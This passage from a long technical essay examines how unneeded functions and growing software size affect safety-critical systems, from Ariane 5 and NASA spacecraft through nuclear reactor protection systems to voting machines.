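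Le Lann finds faults at three stages of this work. When gathering the requirements, the engineers did not state how large the horizontal velocity could become or that alignment had to end at lift-off. When designing the system, they relied on two identical units without showing that the two could not fail together. When sizing the system's parts, they allowed too few bits for the horizontal bias.

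Le Lann argues that software was not the real issue. If the conversion had been built as a circuit with the same 16-bit limit, the rocket would have crashed in the same way. A mathematical proof that the program met its specification would not have prevented the crash either, because the specification did not include the new trajectory.

The unit should have run fewer functions in flight. Replacing its general-purpose processor with a fixed circuit would have made no difference if the circuit had performed the same conversion.

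Le Lann and the board also disagree about why systems acquire so many functions. The board wrote that software is "flexible and expressive and thus encourages highly demanding requirements". Le Lann replies that requirements come from the customer, who does not yet know which parts the engineers will build as hardware and which as software. The quick restart supports Le Lann's view, because Ariane 4's launch controllers needed it. The board's point better explains why the function remained after it was no longer needed. Unused code adds no weight to a rocket, so engineers have less reason to remove it than they would an unused circuit.

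Sources disagree more seriously about the use of two identical units. For the correct units to outvote up to f faulty ones, a system needs more than 2f units. Rushby pointed out that voting also works only if the units fail independently, but identical units share every design error. Le Lann concludes that engineers must either prove that the design contains no such error or use a backup of a different design, like the simpler second systems in some nuclear reactors. ESA said that the board's report did not call the system's architecture into question.

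Ladkin agrees with Le Lann that this was a failure of system engineering. Some of the dispute is about what to call the failure, since the board also criticised the missing trajectory data and the lack of a realistic test of the whole system. Le Lann was also promoting a proof-based method that INRIA had developed. The method would have required someone to state the range of Ariane 5's horizontal velocity, which the project failed to do, but it would have worked only if those figures were right.

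### What comes with a reused part

Leveson found that four of the five software-related spacecraft accidents she examined, including Flight 501, involved unnecessary functions or functions running when they were not needed. Another of the four occurred in April 1999, when a Titan rocket put a military satellite into a useless orbit. The satellite's manufacturer had found early in the programme that a software filter for measurements of the rocket's roll was unnecessary, but the project kept it for "consistency". An engineer entered a wrong value that made the filter reduce every roll measurement to zero.

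Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software began checking for touchdown too early. The engineers had set the checks to start early to avoid sudden changes in the processor's load. As the legs unfolded, their sensors briefly gave a false signal, which the software treated as a landing. It then shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

Leveson chose these cases because they were accidents, so they cannot show how often unneeded functions cause harm. The alignment function had run in flight on Ariane 4 without causing harm, but that record was evidence only about Ariane 4's trajectory. Leveson argues that safe use in one environment provides no information about safety in another, and that reused software may even be less safe than new software because it was designed for a different system. Bought software often has the further problem of including features meant for other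 customers.

*Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* (Leveson and Weiss, 2004) describes a NASA contractor that tried to use aircraft GPS receivers on spacecraft, expecting to save money because the design was already proven. Some faults that had not appeared in flights of minutes or hours could appear in much longer space missions. The documents explained how the receivers worked but often not why, and testing and fixing the software cost far more than the contractor had planned.

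Jézéquel and Meyer propose writing such assumptions into the code as a "contract". The contract would specify the largest horizontal bias the conversion routine could accept, and anyone reusing the routine would have to show that the new system stayed within that limit. At the time, the limit appeared only in an obscure part of a document. Jézéquel and Meyer think a contract would probably have prevented the loss. It would have made the limit easier to find, but checking the new system against it would still have required the trajectory data that the partners had left out.

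Leveson and Weiss suggest reusing specifications instead of finished code, because engineers can examine and change a specification more easily. This is not enough by itself. According to Ladkin, the Ariane engineers rewrote the code for the laser gyroscopes but brought back the unneeded step by reusing the old requirements. Leveson and Weiss therefore also want each specification to record the reasons for every design decision and the conditions it assumes. With such a record, an engineer on Ariane 5 could have seen that the 50 seconds were needed only for a late hold on another rocket.

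The Ariane programme had also made this kind of mistake hard to notice. According to de Dalmau and Gigou's *Ariane-5*, the programme had treated each piece of equipment as a single item, so the software inside was not studied in the same detail and appeared only in the equipment's functional specification. After the accident, ESA gave the company responsible for the rocket's overall design a second role as "software architect", reviewing the software inside every piece of equipment.

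## How NASA's flight software grew, and what reprogramming saved

In 2007, about a decade after Flight 501, NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer commissioned a study of why the agency's spacecraft carried so much flight software, the programs that run on board. Flight software had caused problems on several missions, before launch and in flight, and the office was concerned that these problems would increase as the software grew.

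*NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (Dvorak, 2009) presents the findings of engineers and managers from five institutions, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions. They collected line counts, held meetings at each institution, reviewed earlier research and drew on a 2008 workshop of about a hundred specialists. They defined complexity as how hard something is to understand or verify, so a program can be complex for one engineer and simple for another who knows the theory behind it.

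### Forty years of line counts

The study measured a program's size by counting the lines programmers had written, excluding comments. It usually dated a mission by its launch or by the completion of its main software.

| Mission | Year | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo (crewed) | 1968 | 8,500 |
| Mariner 6 | 1969 | 30 |
| Voyager | 1977 | 3,000 |
| Space Shuttle (crewed) | 1980 | 470,000 |
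| Galileo | 1989 | 8,000 |
| International Space Station (crewed) | 1989 | 1,500,000 |
| Cassini | 1990 | 120,000 |
| Mars Exploration Rovers | 2004 | 555,000 |
| Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter | 2005 | 545,000 |

Dvorak's trend line rises about tenfold every ten years, but the rate depends on which missions one compares. From Voyager to the Mars Exploration Rovers, 27 years later, the growth per decade was

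(555,000 ÷ 3,000)^(10/27) ≈ 6.9 times.

The figure from Mariner 6 to the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter was about 15 times. Dvorak is less confident in the trend for crewed spacecraft, which is based on only three data points.

Three of the five institutions showed no such trend. At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, programs ranged from 28,400 to 149,500 lines between 1997 and 2009 without growing steadily. This did not surprise Goddard's engineers, because many of the center's missions resembled one another. But they expected much more software on LISA, a planned set of three spacecraft that would use lasers to measure the distances between them, because it needed about twice as many sensors and control modes. The Applied Physics Laboratory and the Marshall Space Flight Center also showed no clear growth, so better computers do not necessarily lead to larger programs.

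Dvorak warns that line counts do not measure complexity or even functionality. A short program can be harder to understand than a long one, and projects disagree about whether to count bought software or code that another program generated. In *Is Software Broken?*, Jolly, who was the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's chief systems engineer, gives the spacecraft 250,000 lines, less than half of Dvorak's figure. Garner's analysis of Apollo with Claude covered 130,000 lines, which differs from Dvorak's count by an even larger factor. A twofold difference hardly affects a comparison with Voyager's 3,000 lines, but the Apollo difference is large enough to change any comparison with later crewed spacecraft.

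### The mistakes that testing leaves behind

Dvorak also used line counts to estimate how many mistakes remain in a program after all testing. A good team with a very good process leaves about one defect per 1,000 lines, so a million lines would contain 1,000. Dvorak then assumes that each step up in severity makes defects ten times rarer, which gives

900 benign + 90 medium + 9 potentially fatal ≈ 1,000.

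An exceptionally good process can reduce the rate to one defect per 10,000 lines. A million lines would contain 100 defects and, with the same split, about one that could be fatal. Voyager's 3,000 lines would contain about three defects even at the higher rate of one per 1,000 lines, and about one in forty programs of that size would have a potentially fatal defect. On these assumptions, cutting a program to a tenth of its length removes as many defects as moving from a very good process to an exceptional one.

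Dvorak calls the first estimate a thought experiment. The split by severity is an assumption, and many defects never cause a failure because the conditions that would trigger them never arise. NASA also tries to operate spacecraft only in ways it has tested. But small failures can combine, as they did in the loss of the Mars Global Surveyor. The estimate also treats every line as equally risky, which fits poorly with Dvorak's own warning about line counts.

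The Space Shuttle's software shows how much effort a careful process can take. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), about 275 people supported it. When they found a fault, they removed it, identified its cause, corrected the weakness in their process that had let it through, and searched for similar faults. They could not rely on testing alone, because showing that software fails less than once in ten million hours would require running it for more than a thousand years.

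The Shuttle's computers had little memory, so they loaded only the code for the current phase, such as ascent or re-entry. This resembles the Ariane inquiry board's rule against running unneeded functions in flight. But the 420,000 lines of flight code depended on another 1.4 million lines of ground software, which the team used to build and test the flight code. The ground software had to be just as good, because a mistake in it could hide an error in the flight code or load the wrong version.

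### Why the programs grew

Dvorak attributes most of the growth to more ambitious missions. A spacecraft landing on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth, and many other spacecraft are out of contact for hours or days. Some collect more data than they can transmit, so their computers must select or compress it. Better hardware will let spacecraft do even more on board. Mikaelian (2026) proposes using a new NASA processor that delivers 100 times the performance per watt of older radiation-resistant ones, enough to run AI on a spacecraft.

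Some flight software growth comes from fixing problems elsewhere in the spacecraft. While testing the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, engineers found a hardware fault that could have left the spacecraft with outdated Sun sensor readings and caused it to lose power. They had no time to replace the electronics before the launch window, so they added software to detect the fault and reset the equipment or switch to the spare. Jolly calls software "the last refuge for fixing problems" because it is usually the only thing engineers can still change.

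Jolly took part in a Lockheed Martin review that listed about 130 causes of software delays and overspending. Most involved a poor understanding of a requirement or an interface, and relatively few were coding errors. Jolly also found that code size had more than doubled between Mars Global Surveyor and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. The two spacecraft had similar functions, so more ambitious mission goals alone do not easily explain the increase.

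Unjustified requirements add code too. On one mission, a scientist asked for "99% data completeness", which meant that almost nothing could interrupt the observations, so the programmers designed a system with duplicate parts and rapid fault detection. When somebody later questioned the figure, the scientist quickly relaxed it, but by then the team had built the more complicated system. Dvorak found that the reasons for requirements were often missing or superficial and, like Leveson and Weiss, recommends recording a reason for each one.

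Buying software can save work, but engineers often cannot separate out the features meant for other customers and have to test those too. Sometimes they must write extra code to turn a feature off. Dvorak advises that before buying software, a project should compare the cost of testing the unwanted features with the cost of writing only the wanted ones.

### Work that moves to the operators

Dvorak distinguishes essential functionality, which a system needs to meet its justified requirements, from incidental complexity, which is difficulty that comes from how engineers built the system. The scientist's 99% figure was neither a justified requirement nor a programming mistake, and the solution was to drop it.

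The usual design for handling faults in flight is an example of incidental complexity. Many spacecraft have one program that carries out planned commands and another that takes over when something goes wrong. Engineers must define what counts as success in both programs and ensure that each takes control at the right time without disturbing the other. Robert Rasmussen, a JPL engineer who contributed to the study, argues that a single control program could do both jobs with no loss of function and would be easier to test.

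Engineers can move essential functionality, for example from software to hardware or from the spacecraft to the ground, but they cannot remove it while the requirement stands. When a project is late, managers often consider dropping a function or leaving a defect in place. They ask whether the spacecraft's operators can work around it, and if so, the discussion often ends there. Each workaround is usually small, but a mission can accumulate hundreds. Operators then have to remember these exceptions throughout the mission to make up for work that programmers would have done once.

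Dvorak concludes that this increases the risk of operator error. The conclusion is based on engineers' experience, because NASA did not collect software data consistently enough to compare missions. The Cassini mission to Saturn dropped a feature for sequencing commands but later restored it because an operations engineer showed that some observations would be impossible without it. Moving work to people is sometimes sensible, though. LISA's designers left ground controllers to manage the three spacecraft as a group, which kept the flight software much smaller. Cutting a function makes the mission safer if it was unnecessary or somebody else can perform it more reliably.

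### Repairs from a great distance

Galileo and Voyager 1 are the strongest evidence against fixing a computer's functions in advance. NASA built Galileo, its Jupiter orbiter, to send up to 134,400 bits a second, according to *Optimizing the Galileo space communication link*. But its main antenna failed to open fully, leaving only a much weaker one. FlightGlobal reported that without changes, this antenna would have sent 8 to 16 bits a second from Jupiter. At 10 bits a second, a five-million-bit picture that should have taken 37 seconds to send would have taken almost six days.

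Engineers loaded new software into Galileo's computer for its probe's descent into Jupiter's atmosphere, and planned to load a second set in March 1996 for the main mission. The redesigned link compressed data on board and used new error-correcting codes, which add extra bits so that receivers can repair damaged messages. On the ground, NASA combined the signals from antennas in Australia and California. FlightGlobal reported an improved rate of 160 bits a second, which would allow the same picture to be sent in less than nine hours.

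Reprogramming was therefore only part of the rescue, and the link remained more than 800 times slower than planned. ASK Magazine (2013) reports that the scientists had to set new priorities and sometimes planned changes to the instruments' software to use data more efficiently. But nobody could have added compression after launch if Galileo's programs had been woven permanently into its memory, as Apollo's were. Dvorak lists this compression among the causes of software growth.

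On 14 November 2023, 46 years after its launch, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data, although it still received commands. Scientific American reports that it was transmitting a repeating pattern of ones and zeros. The fault was in one of its three computers, the flight data subsystem, which packages measurements for transmission. According to NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution*, engineers sent a command in March 2024 that made the computer return a copy of its memory, including its program, and found that part of the memory was corrupted.

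A single memory chip had failed, and some of the program's code was lost. The engineers decided to store that code elsewhere, but no free space was large enough for all of it, so they divided it into sections. They adjusted the sections to still work together and corrected every reference to the old locations. According to NASA, they sent the section for engineering data on 18 April. A signal took 22½ hours to reach the spacecraft and as long to return, and on 20 April they saw that the repair had worked. They then began moving the code for science data.

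Both spacecraft had very small programs, about 8,000 lines on Galileo and 3,000 on Voyager by the study's count. Neither carried a large set of spare functions, but engineers could load a different program when conditions changed. Voyager's repair also needed unused memory, which a designer fitting the computer to its exact task might have left out.

The evidence is therefore stronger for keeping the installed program small than for building hardware that can do nothing else. Being able to replace a program also creates a security risk, because anyone who gained control of the command link could replace it too. Dvorak notes that protecting spacecraft from hackers makes their software more complex.

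### From Apollo to Orion

The 2009 study forecast that Orion, NASA's new crewed spacecraft, would need over a million lines of code. Orion carried four people around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026. NASA's *Avionics and Software*, updated that September, lists over 750,000 lines for Orion's primary flight computers. That is below the forecast, but it excludes software on the spacecraft's other computers, including some that process video and help with navigation.

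Orion's computers also do work that Apollo's did not. In a passage reproduced in 512 Pixels' *Building Artemis II’s Fault-Tolerant Computer*, Logan Kugler notes that Apollo's crews controlled power and life support largely through switches and relays. Orion's software runs power, communications and temperature control as well as guidance. Much of its growth therefore came from moving existing jobs into software, which can do them even if the spacecraft loses contact with Earth. The crew can still take manual control.

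The software on the rocket that launched Orion has a much narrower task, controlling the first eight minutes of flight. It has about 50,000 lines, a fifteenth as many as the software on Orion's primary computers. In one two-week period, NASA engineers ran about 58,000 test cases for Artemis II, more than one per line. Few large programs could receive so much testing for their size, although this does not prove that the software was free of errors.

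Orion's flight computer modules can restart in flight, unlike Ariane 5's units. *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026) describes four modules, each with two processors that check each other. If the two disagree, the module stops sending commands, resets itself, gets the current state of the flight from the other modules and rejoins them within 22 seconds.

Restarting does not correct a programming error that all four modules share. Orion therefore has a backup computer of a different type, with independently developed software, which can complete re-entry and critical engine burns by itself. Le Lann had called for a backup of a different design after Flight 501. NASA has to write and test a second program for this backup, but it accepted the extra software to reduce the danger from any one mistake.

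### Reusing software at JPL

JPL's programs are still growing. In *Evaluating Flight Software Effort Estimation and Reusability Approaches for Planetary Exploration*, Mikaelian, Manglapus and Tuszynski count 366,930 handwritten lines and 330,934 automatically generated ones in a version of the software for Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons. Generators usually produce more code than a programmer would write for the same function, so the total includes some incidental complexity, which can make the software harder to test and correct.

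JPL has tried to avoid writing so much new code by reusing old programs, but its plans have often been too optimistic. The project for SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture, expected to reuse 83% of its code but managed only 32%. Europa Clipper's first estimate was that 39% of its code would come from earlier missions, but the figure later fell below 5%. Reuse worked much better when the task had hardly changed. The replacement for the lost Orbiting Carbon Observatory, for example, reused almost all of the original's software.

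Across JPL, average software reuse rose from 26% in 2009 to 47% in 2018, though not steadily. Engineers usually copied an old program and changed it to suit the new mission, an approach they call "clone and own". This lets them remove what they don't need, but corrections to the original don't reach the copy automatically. Editing the old code can also take longer than rewriting it.

JPL therefore began developing a common core that missions could reuse without changes. Using a cost model, Mikaelian and colleagues estimate that an unchanged core would have reduced the work on Europa Clipper's software by about 22%, compared with 6% for a copied and modified one. But making all of Clipper's software highly reusable would have increased the work by about 15%. Code written for several missions must also handle more situations than any one mission needs, which brings back the problem of unwanted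 features.

Clipper's designers limited how far a fault in one component could spread by giving each component its own area of memory and fixed periods in which to run. The fixed periods replaced JPL's earlier system of priorities and are closer to the boxcar scheduler that Apollo's programmers had rejected. Unlike that scheduler, Clipper's operating system interrupts a component when its time runs out, so the others can still start on time.

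## Reactor protection systems: a simple second system beside a complex one

Orion's backup computer has to be able to bring the spacecraft home by itself. The backup for a nuclear reactor's protection system needs to do much less, because a reactor is in a safe state once it is shut down and water is carrying away the heat that the fuel still produces.

A protection system measures quantities such as pressure and temperature and compares them with set limits. If a reading goes outside its limit, it shuts down, or "trips", the reactor, usually by dropping control rods that stop the chain reaction. It also starts emergency equipment such as cooling pumps. A separate control system keeps the plant running normally, and the protection system can overrule it. Rushby compares this arrangement with security kernels, which also put the most critical work in a small part of the system.

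### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a reactor on the east coast of England, has two protection systems. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) reports that each has four channels and shuts down the reactor when at least two of them signal for it. One faulty channel therefore cannot cause a shutdown by itself, and the system can still shut down the reactor if two channels stop working. But the four channels of the primary system run the same software, so a programming mistake could disable them all, as one did with both of Ariane 5's guidance units. The secondary system is hard-wired and does not depend on software.

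Comparing readings with limits should not take much code, yet the primary system has about 100,000 lines and a similar amount of configuration data. These figures come from *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that advised Britain's nuclear safety authorities. One reason for the size was a decision to make the software adjustable for future plants, which also made it harder to analyse. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives another reason, which is that the primary system does much more than trip the reactor. It also tests its own hardware and manages its four channels so that it is rarely out of service.

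The plant's safety case, the evidence that it is safe enough to run, set a target for each system's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails to act when needed. The target was 10^-3, or one failure in 1,000 demands, for the primary system and 10^-4 for the simpler, hard-wired one, which therefore had to be ten times as reliable.

The secondary system also had less to do. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system only against the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989). The reactor therefore depends on the complex primary system alone in the rarest emergencies.

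Some of the primary system's extra functions may be worth having. Canadian CANDU reactors began using computers to decide when to trip in the early 1980s. By 1991 the computers had run for a total of 288 computer-years, and every computer failure had been safe, making an unnecessary trip more likely rather than a missed one. About one in four failures in the conventional equipment was potentially unsafe. Littlewood and colleagues report that the difference was largely due to self-checks and continuous testing, which a designer who wanted the shortest possible program might have left out.

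The study group also considered the view that engineers need not worry about design faults if they keep a system simple and hard-wired. It found some truth in this, partly because hardware designers know that each added component makes a breakdown more likely. They therefore tend to leave out what they do not need, which also leaves fewer places for design mistakes.

### Rules for keeping functions out

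The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2007), also known as DI&C-ISG-04, asks designers to keep safety systems simple. It also asks them to keep functions not needed for safety out of those systems, even if the functions would improve reliability. The NRC's reason is that extra functions make errors and failures more likely.

The guidance gives the example of comparing sensors in different safety divisions, the separate sets of equipment that back each other up. The comparison could reveal a faulty sensor, but it would require a connection through which one division might disturb another. The NRC therefore wants it done outside the safety system. An applicant may still propose an extra function, but must show that it does not significantly increase the likelihood of software errors and justify its definition of "significantly".

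Other provisions limit how outside equipment can affect a safety computer:

- A separate processor handles messages and leaves them in shared memory. The safety processor has priority in using that memory and must be able to finish its work without it.
- Messages have a fixed format, and the system sends every item in every cycle, whether or not it has changed. The workload is therefore the same on a quiet day as in an emergency.
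- No message from outside may make the safety processor jump to a different part of its program.
- While a division is operating, a physical disconnection or a hard-wired interlock has to prevent changes to its software. The NRC does not accept a disconnection that itself relies on software.

Apollo's computer had no protection of the first kind, so pulses from the rendezvous radar could take time away from the landing.

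According to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*, the agency closed DI&C-ISG-04 after moving its content into Regulatory Guide 1.152, Revision 4, in July 2023. This guide endorses, with some exceptions, a 2016 IEEE standard. More changes may follow, since an executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. That December, the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adopting a newer edition of the general standard for reactor safety systems, which requires redundant channels to be independent.

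Engineers configure the circuits of a programmable logic chip for one task, which the chip can do without running a program. But they describe those circuits in a language much like a programming language and can make the same kinds of mistakes. The 2016 IEEE standard therefore covers any device that relies on "software instructions or programmable logic", so a designer can't avoid its rules by using such a chip. In Britain, a licensing document published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives these chips their own chapter. Littlewood and colleagues had already argued that complex chips resemble software more than conventional hardware, because they mostly fail through design faults.

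American rules do not always require a second system of a different kind. A draft guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, lists three methods the NRC then accepted for dealing with a software fault common to several channels: different designs within the system, testing, or other defensive measures (NEI, 2021). Designers still use the Sizewell arrangement, though. When ONR assessed the HPR1000, a newer reactor design, it found that the hardware-based platform for the secondary protection system was different enough from the other layers of defence.

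### The worm at Davis-Besse

A worm infection at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows the value of keeping a protection system off other networks. On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm, which copied itself between Microsoft database servers, entered the operating company's network through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. It then spread to the plant's network and flooded it with traffic.

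For almost five hours, the operators had no safety parameter display, which gathers the most important readings on one screen. They lost the plant process computer for about six hours. Analogue instruments still showed the readings. The worm did not affect the equipment that would have tripped the reactor, because the protection system did not depend on the infected network.

The reactor had been shut down for repairs for almost a year, so the incident did not test how operators would handle an emergency without their display. The worm was not aimed at the plant and disabled the display by using up the network's capacity. An attacker who knew the plant might have tried to show the operators false readings instead.

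The display did not need a path to a contractor's computers. Removing that path would have prevented this infection, as would installing a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier. The plant had taken neither step, but separating the protection system from the network still kept it from being infected.

### What testing can establish

A protection system that outsiders cannot reach may still fail when it is needed. Testers cannot try every combination of inputs. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, just 50 sensors with 100 possible values each give 10^100 combinations. Testers therefore try a sample and use statistics.

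If a system fails on a proportion p of demands, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. For p = 10^-3 and n = 4,600, this is

0.999^4,600 ≈ 0.01.

A system that missed Sizewell B's target would have at most a 1% chance of passing 4,600 tests. Each test of the primary system took about five minutes, so 4,600 would take 16 days. A target of 10^-4 needs 46,000 tests, or about 160 days. Littlewood and colleagues think that testing might support a claim of about 10^-4, at considerable expense, but not a claim orders of magnitude stronger. The British regulator's guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008) also treats 10^-4 as the best claim anyone can justify for a computer-based safety system.

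According to Kuball's (2024) slides for the power company EDF Energy, the calculation is valid only if testers draw the tests at random from a realistic model of how the plant will use the system, no test influences the next, and the testers notice every failure. Using the wrong model would be like testing Ariane 5's guidance unit with Ariane 4's trajectory.

Some industries need far stronger claims. A common target for aircraft controls is one failure in 10^9 hours. As a year has 8,760 hours, the average wait for a single failure would be

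10^9 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 114,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a slightly stricter case, a 10^-9 chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10^10 hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

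Engineers could instead try to predict a program's final reliability from how quickly it improves as they correct it. Butler and Finelli examined this idea with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first correction and on fewer than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

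Both calculations concern systems that receive inputs many times a second. Butler and Finelli accept that if a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing might be enough. Demands on a protection system are also rare, but each test at Sizewell B took five minutes, so the same number of tests would take about 130 years. Testing is practical for reactors mainly because their reliability targets are lower. If a reactor needs to trip once a year, a system that fails on one demand in 1,000 will miss a trip about once in 1,000 years.

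### Combining two channels

A second system could reduce that risk further. The probability that both systems fail on the same demand is usually higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities, because some demands are harder than others for both systems. Two systems that each fail with probability 10^-3 per demand would both fail on one demand in a million if their failures were independent.

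Suppose that 1% of demands are hard and each system fails on a tenth of those, but never on the rest. Each then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 10^-3 of all demands. Even if their failures on the hard demands are unrelated, both fail on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-4

of all demands, which is 100 times the figure from simple multiplication. Littlewood and colleagues suggest assuming that a second, independently written program makes a system little more than ten times as reliable.

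Littlewood, who chaired the study group, had been involved in assessing Sizewell B in the early 1990s. That experience led to a different calculation for a complex channel A with a simple backup, B. Let p be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let q be the probability that B contains any fault that could ever stop it from tripping the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby proved that

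P(both fail) ≤ p × q.

The system is safe if A works, and also if B has no fault. It can fail only if A fails on this demand and B is faulty. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that a faulty B always fails when A does. Whether B is faulty was settled when its designers finished it and does not change from one demand to the next. So once p and q are known, learning that B is faulty reveals nothing about whether A will fail this time, and the two probabilities can be multiplied. With p = 10^-3 and q = 10^-2,

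P(both fail) ≤ 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5.

The result holds only if either channel can make the reactor safe by itself and the two share very little equipment. It excludes failures caused by broken components, which engineers would have to add separately. It also applies only to demands that both channels are designed to handle, so in the rare emergencies that Sizewell B's secondary system does not cover, the probability of failure is still p.

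In practice, nobody knows p and q exactly, and doubts about one can affect the other. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the designers understood the plant well, so that both numbers are practically zero, or badly, so that p is 2 × 10^-3 and q is 2 × 10^-2. The averages are still 10^-3 and 10^-2, but the average of the product is

½ × (2 × 10^-3) × (2 × 10^-2) = 2 × 10^-5,

twice the earlier figure. A later method by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo allows for such connections by adding the doubts together. If assessors are 95% confident that p is below 10^-4 and 90% confident that q is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the chance of both channels failing is below 10^-8.

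### Why the second channel has to be simple

The formula is useful only if q is small. If B almost certainly contains a fault, q is close to 1 and the bound is no better than p, the figure for A alone. Dvorak's rough figures for NASA software imply about nine potentially fatal defects in a million lines of carefully written code. If defects occur at random, the chance of at least one is

1,000 lines: 1 − e^(−0.009) ≈ 0.9%  
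100,000 lines: 1 − e^(−0.9) ≈ 59%.

A thousand-line channel would have a probability of containing such a defect close to the example's q of 10^-2, while a program as long as Sizewell B's primary software would be more likely than not to contain one. Dvorak's figures were assumptions about spacecraft, so they are weak evidence of the true value for any reactor, but they illustrate how quickly a claim of perfection becomes implausible as a program grows.

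Evidence for a small q is also easier to get when the design is simple. Engineers can write down exactly what the channel must do, prove mathematically that it does so, and test it without seeing a failure. If a final test reveals a failure, they have to give up the claim and replace the channel, whereas a complex channel can fail a few tests and still meet its target for p.

The weakest part of the method is the value of q. Testers can estimate p by counting failures, but they can't estimate q this way because a particular channel either has a fault or does not. Littlewood and Rushby therefore interpret q as the proportion of faulty designs among all those that similar people and methods might have produced, a proportion nobody can observe directly. They acknowledge that engineers have no experience of estimating such a number and say they chose 10^-2 to be cautious.

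### Shared mistakes, false trips and new connections

Even a perfect B can be given the wrong job. If the engineers set a temperature limit too high for both channels, both will wait too long. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a third number, C, the probability of a mistake that affects both channels. They suggest 10^-5, which makes the total

10^-5 + 10^-3 × 10^-2 ≈ 2 × 10^-5.

Once C is included, improving the channels soon stops reducing the total by much. If p and q were both 10^-4, their product would be 10^-8, but the total would still be about 10^-5. A simple channel is easier to check against its requirements, but someone still has to find out whether those requirements are right for the plant.

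The second channel can also trip the reactor when nothing is wrong. Either channel can cause a false trip on its own at any time, whereas a trip is missed only if both channels fail when a shutdown is needed, which is rare. False trips cost money and can also affect safety, so Sizewell B's designers had to limit them too. Littlewood and Rushby include both kinds of error in their estimate of the total risk. Simplicity helps here too, because a simple channel may also be free of faults that cause false trips.

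A second system also needs connections to the plant. If both systems control the same pump or valve, a device has to select between conflicting commands, and the NRC's guidance has a separate section on such devices. Shutting down a reactor avoids much of this difficulty because either system can trigger the shutdown alone.

The danger is greater when other equipment can block the simple system's output. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines lost power because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the one in charge could not send commands to the pumps. A separate, simpler device monitored the fuel levels and could warn when they were low, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its signal unless both fuel computers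 had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended letting the simpler device trigger the warning in all circumstances.

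## Voting machines and other single-purpose devices built on general-purpose computers

Counting votes is simple addition, a much easier job than protecting a reactor. Yet most voting machines contain a general-purpose computer with far more software than counting requires.

In Princeton CITP's *The anomaly of cheap complexity*, the computer scientist Andrew Appel quotes the US National Academies study *Securing the Vote*, which lists the layers between a vote-counting program and the transistors that carry it out. These layers include the user interface, the operating system, the program that starts the computer, and further programs stored inside the processor and the disk drive. An attacker who controls any of them could swap in a fraudulent counting program just as the real one should run, so inspectors might still find the correct program on the disk.

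### Why makers buy more computer than they need

Appel found an explanation for all these layers in a 2018 talk by the security researcher Thomas Dullien. For most of history, a complicated device cost more to build than a simple one, but in computing it is often cheaper to buy a very complicated device and make it imitate a simple one. Dullien calls this the anomaly of cheap complexity.

A general-purpose chip can be cheaper than a simpler one designed for a single job. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so one chip can serve thousands of different products, and factories make so many that the design adds almost nothing to the price of each. Some general-purpose processors cost pennies, though they are more powerful than some supercomputers of the twentieth century. If a company instead spent $2 million designing a special chip for 20,000 voting machines, the design alone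 would add $100 to the cost of each machine. Similarly, a small custom operating system would be expensive, while a huge general-purpose one is free.

The maker then uses software to hide the abilities the product does not need. A blog's summary of the talk *Security, Moore's Law, and Cheap Complexity* (2018) describes software as a way to create a simplified machine from a complex processor, and attacks as ways to unlock the complexity again. The thermostat with a general-purpose chip and one short program was such a machine.

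Dullien's argument explains why makers choose general-purpose parts, but it doesn't measure the resulting loss of security. He also said that, in his experience, only controlling complexity had produced real security gains. Price is not always the deciding factor. Sizewell B's owners paid for a hard-wired second system, but a county has much less money to spend on each voting machine.

### A machine that could run only its own code

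In *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?* (2009), Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues tested how much protection a simpler design gives. A direct-recording electronic machine (DRE) stores votes in computer memory. The team chose the Sequoia AVC Advantage, then still used in New Jersey and Louisiana, as a best case because it "only does one thing: count votes".

The machine's design dates from the early 1980s. The machine has an 8-bit Z80 processor, and all its software fits on three 64 KB read-only memory chips. Its circuits also prevent it from running instructions from writable memory, halting the machine with an error message if the processor tries to fetch one. This blocks the usual attack, in which someone sends in new instructions disguised as data.

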